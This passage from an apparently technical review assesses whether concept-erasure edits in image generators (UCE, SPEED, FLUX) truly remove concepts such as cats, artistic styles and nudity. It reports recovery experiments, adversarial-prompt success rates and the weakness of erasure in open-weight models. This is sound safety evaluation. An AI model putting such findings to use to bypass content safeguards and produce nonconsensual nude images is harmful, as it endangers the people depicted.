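| Seurat's style | 78% | not tested | 91% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With random features, the rate never exceeded 9% for these three methods. Seven of the 11 untested combinations involve SPEED. UCE had enough usable cases for the same seven concepts, so SPEED must have suppressed them too rarely to test.

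The percentages in the table are probably too high, because each is the better result of the two ranking rules and Shi and colleagues made some design choices after seeing test results. When they fixed the directions in advance and generated new pictures for the cat erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for the control. That is far below the 76% in the table and below their own threshold. In a related comparison, features chosen by another method restored the cat in 21 of 48 pictures, so the outcome depends heavily on which features the auditor selects.

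Some of the recovered pictures were also poor. The detector accepted cat fur without a cat, and the restored bicycles often appeared as repeated frames that displaced the person in the prompt. Human raters still found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 sampled pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In a trial on FLUX against a double-projection edit, the selected features recovered the concept in 11 of 48 cases and random features did so in 8 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

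A concept can remain in the model even when one method fails to recover it. Under one ranking rule, adding the average difference in activity between target and contrast prompts worked better on styles than the selected features did (37% compared with 24%). It brought back brushwork like Van Gogh's and Monet's, which the selected features had mostly failed to restore.

A successful recovery is also ambiguous evidence that the edited model still knows the concept. The added direction comes from the original model, and it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The edited model can evidently turn that direction into a picture, but the direction may supply part of what the edit removed. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much knowledge remains. The same kind of direction could be tested on a model trained without any pictures of cats. If it failed there, its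 success in an edited model would be stronger evidence that knowledge of cats survived the edit.

### When blocking ordinary prompts is enough

Weng and colleagues call text prompts the typical way to use an image generator and say that an attacker will rarely have access to the edited model's weights. An edit that stops ordinary prompts from producing a concept can therefore be worthwhile even if the model could still generate it.

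Someone who asks for a portrait and gets an unwanted nude isn't looking for the concept and won't search for a special embedding to reach it. For these users, the edit only has to work across the varied prompts that people write, and how well it does so depends on the concept. When Moon and colleagues tested UCE on varied prompts, it almost eliminated celebrities and fictional characters, but nudity still appeared about half as often as before the edit.

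The reply also holds fairly well for a hosted service that accepts only text. The operator controls the weights, the embeddings and the sampler, so a user can only vary the wording. In Moon and colleagues' test with adversarial prompts, UCE held the rate for celebrities to 0.1%, compared with 45.0% for the unedited model. For nudity the rate was 42.7%, and two other methods of finding adversarial prompts succeeded in 94% and 99% of cases. A service that must block nudity would still need other safeguards, such as a filter on the finished image.

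If the service accepts images, the harm depends on what the user uploads. A user who uploads a drawing of Snoopy and gets Snoopy back has gained little, but someone who uploads a photograph of a real person and has the model replace the clothing could cause serious harm. An edit that acts only on text offers weak protection when the surrounding picture supplies much of the context.

Blocking ordinary prompts does little against a determined user who can download the model. Novello and Tonello favour changing the weights because users with access to them can bypass filters, but the same access lets users learn an embedding that recovers the erased concept from the edited model. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.4 do not even need to do this, because the original weights are public.

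Blocking prompts also doesn't show that a model no longer contains someone's likeness or style. An artist who wants a company to stop imitating their work on request may be satisfied if prompts with their name no longer work, but these edits haven't been shown to remove what the model learned from an artist's paintings. Moon and colleagues, who present their method as a way to answer takedown requests, warn that their scores measure relative suppression and don't certify complete removal.
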